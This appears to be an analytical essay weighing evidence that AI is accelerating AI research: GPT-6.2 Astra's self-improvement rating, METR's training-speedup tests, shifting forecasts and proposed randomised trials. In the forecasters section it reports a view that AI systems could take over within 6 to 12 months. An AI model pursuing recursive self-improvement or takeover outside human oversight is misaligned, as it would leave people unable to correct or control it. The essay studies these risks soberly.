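On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was OpenAI's first public model with that rating, and the company responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, didn't reach High.

According to therandomarchivist, in one of the tests behind the rating, each model rewrote the code that trains a small language model to make training faster. Astra cut training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. The experiments were short and ran on only one type of chip, the H100.

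How impressive this is depends on how good the starting code was. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar test that METR ran with older models, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR let six AI models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Two older models showed no improvement once METR had checked for random noise.

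METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1%, mostly on ideas that failed. It then calculated the budget up to which a model would achieve more than a person for the same money. That budget was no more than $3,300 for any of the six models, so they were worth using only for small improvements. Astra might do much better. But cutting 43% from an untuned start may take less skill than cutting 1% from a record that experts have worked on for two years, and AI companies' own training code is closer to the second case.

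Another benchmark, RSI Arena, gave ten AI agents a budget for experiments and a model that had learned from text but had not been trained to follow instructions. All ten agents turned the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the original model and a professionally trained version. This is real AI research work, but people already know how to do it, and to speed up progress at the frontier an AI has to find new improvements.

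The rating is therefore good evidence that Astra can do some of a research engineer's job, but weak evidence about acceleration, because none of these tests measured how much faster OpenAI's next model will arrive.

### How forecasters and sceptics reacted

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" within a week of METR's assessment. Such an AI would automate coding completely and match the best human's research judgement. One of the group's members, Eli Lifland, moved his median date from around 2030 to 2027. Zvi, in a second article, quotes the group's view that this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Its members also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

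The *AI 2027* team says that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as their 2025 scenario predicted for five months later. They had expected benchmark trends to slow down, if they changed at all, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of the acceleration that followed at about 4%. They think people now contribute mainly research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, and they expect AI to acquire that too.

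A result that someone thought so unlikely should change their mind a lot, but should also make them check the measurement. Suppose a real acceleration of this size had a 4% chance beforehand, and an assessment like METR's would detect it 60% of the time. If such an assessment also had a 10% chance of finding an acceleration that wasn't there, the probability that it was real would be 20%. With a 2% chance of a false alarm, it would be 56%. Apart from the 4%, these figures are invented. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that the index alone could easily mislead. The redacted evidence might make a false alarm much less likely, but outsiders can't tell.

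Paul Christiano also revised his forecast after the assessment. According to Zvi, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon if nothing changes, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on his group, so these forecasts mostly show how experienced forecasters read one document and aren't independent pieces of evidence for an acceleration. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected.

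In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, partly because of results on TasteVal, a benchmark of research taste. Performance on TasteVal has doubled about every three months when measured by how much experimental compute an AI's judgement saves, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality reached on a fixed budget. If research taste is the reason people are still needed, a forecast depends heavily on which measure is closer to real research.

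Naam argues that all such forecasts rest on benchmarks that AI's performance on real work contradicts. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the index implies AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it manages inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it manages at Google. He concedes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, but says performance on real tasks is improving too slowly for that. This is a serious objection to predictions that AI will soon do research alone. It weakens METR's finding much less, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and a tool that often fails can still double the pace of people who notice the failures.

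### Experiments that would settle the cause

METR had to infer AI's contribution from what people told it and from what else had changed. A company could instead measure that contribution by withholding AI from whole projects chosen at random. METR (2025) used the same method in a trial with software developers, though not on whole projects, and considered it promising for early warning that AI is automating AI research.

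Anthropic could list its next 150 research projects on training efficiency and randomly choose which teams may use AI. After three months, engineers who didn't know which teams had AI would test every proposed improvement and measure how much computing power it saves. If project results vary as much as the task times in the earlier example, 33 projects in each group would be enough to detect a doubling, and 71 to detect a 1.6-fold gain. Research results probably vary more than that, since most ideas fail and a few help a great deal, so the company might need several hundred projects.

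The trial would also slow the company relative to its competitors, because half its teams would work without their best tool. A less disruptive trial would give the newest internal model to a random half of the teams six weeks before the rest. This would measure only what the newest model adds to the previous one, but the company could repeat the trial with each new model and multiply the measured gains to estimate their combined effect.

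In both designs, teams without the tool would still benefit from other teams' AI-written code and data, so the measured effect would be too small. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole departments together, but it would then have far fewer units to compare. A trial also has to give both groups the same access to chips. If teams with AI propose five times as many experiments and take the other teams' places in the queue, they will look better partly because the others are waiting.

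A separate measurement would show whether improvements in individual projects add up to faster progress overall. Every three months, the company could use its best current methods to train a small and a medium-sized model with a fixed amount of compute, then record how well each predicts text outside its training data. This excludes the effect of bigger training runs, and the results are harder to improve by training for benchmarks. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a history of this kind of prediction error in November and proposed that other companies do the same to track the pace of progress.

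Repeating the randomised trial alongside these training runs would test the explosion claim more directly. If AI multiplied the output of research projects by 1.5, 1.8 and then 2.3 in three successive quarters, and the fixed-compute models improved faster each quarter, the loop would be getting stronger. If the multiplier stayed at 1.8 while progress kept speeding up, the company would have to look for the cause in its new staff, chips or training methods.
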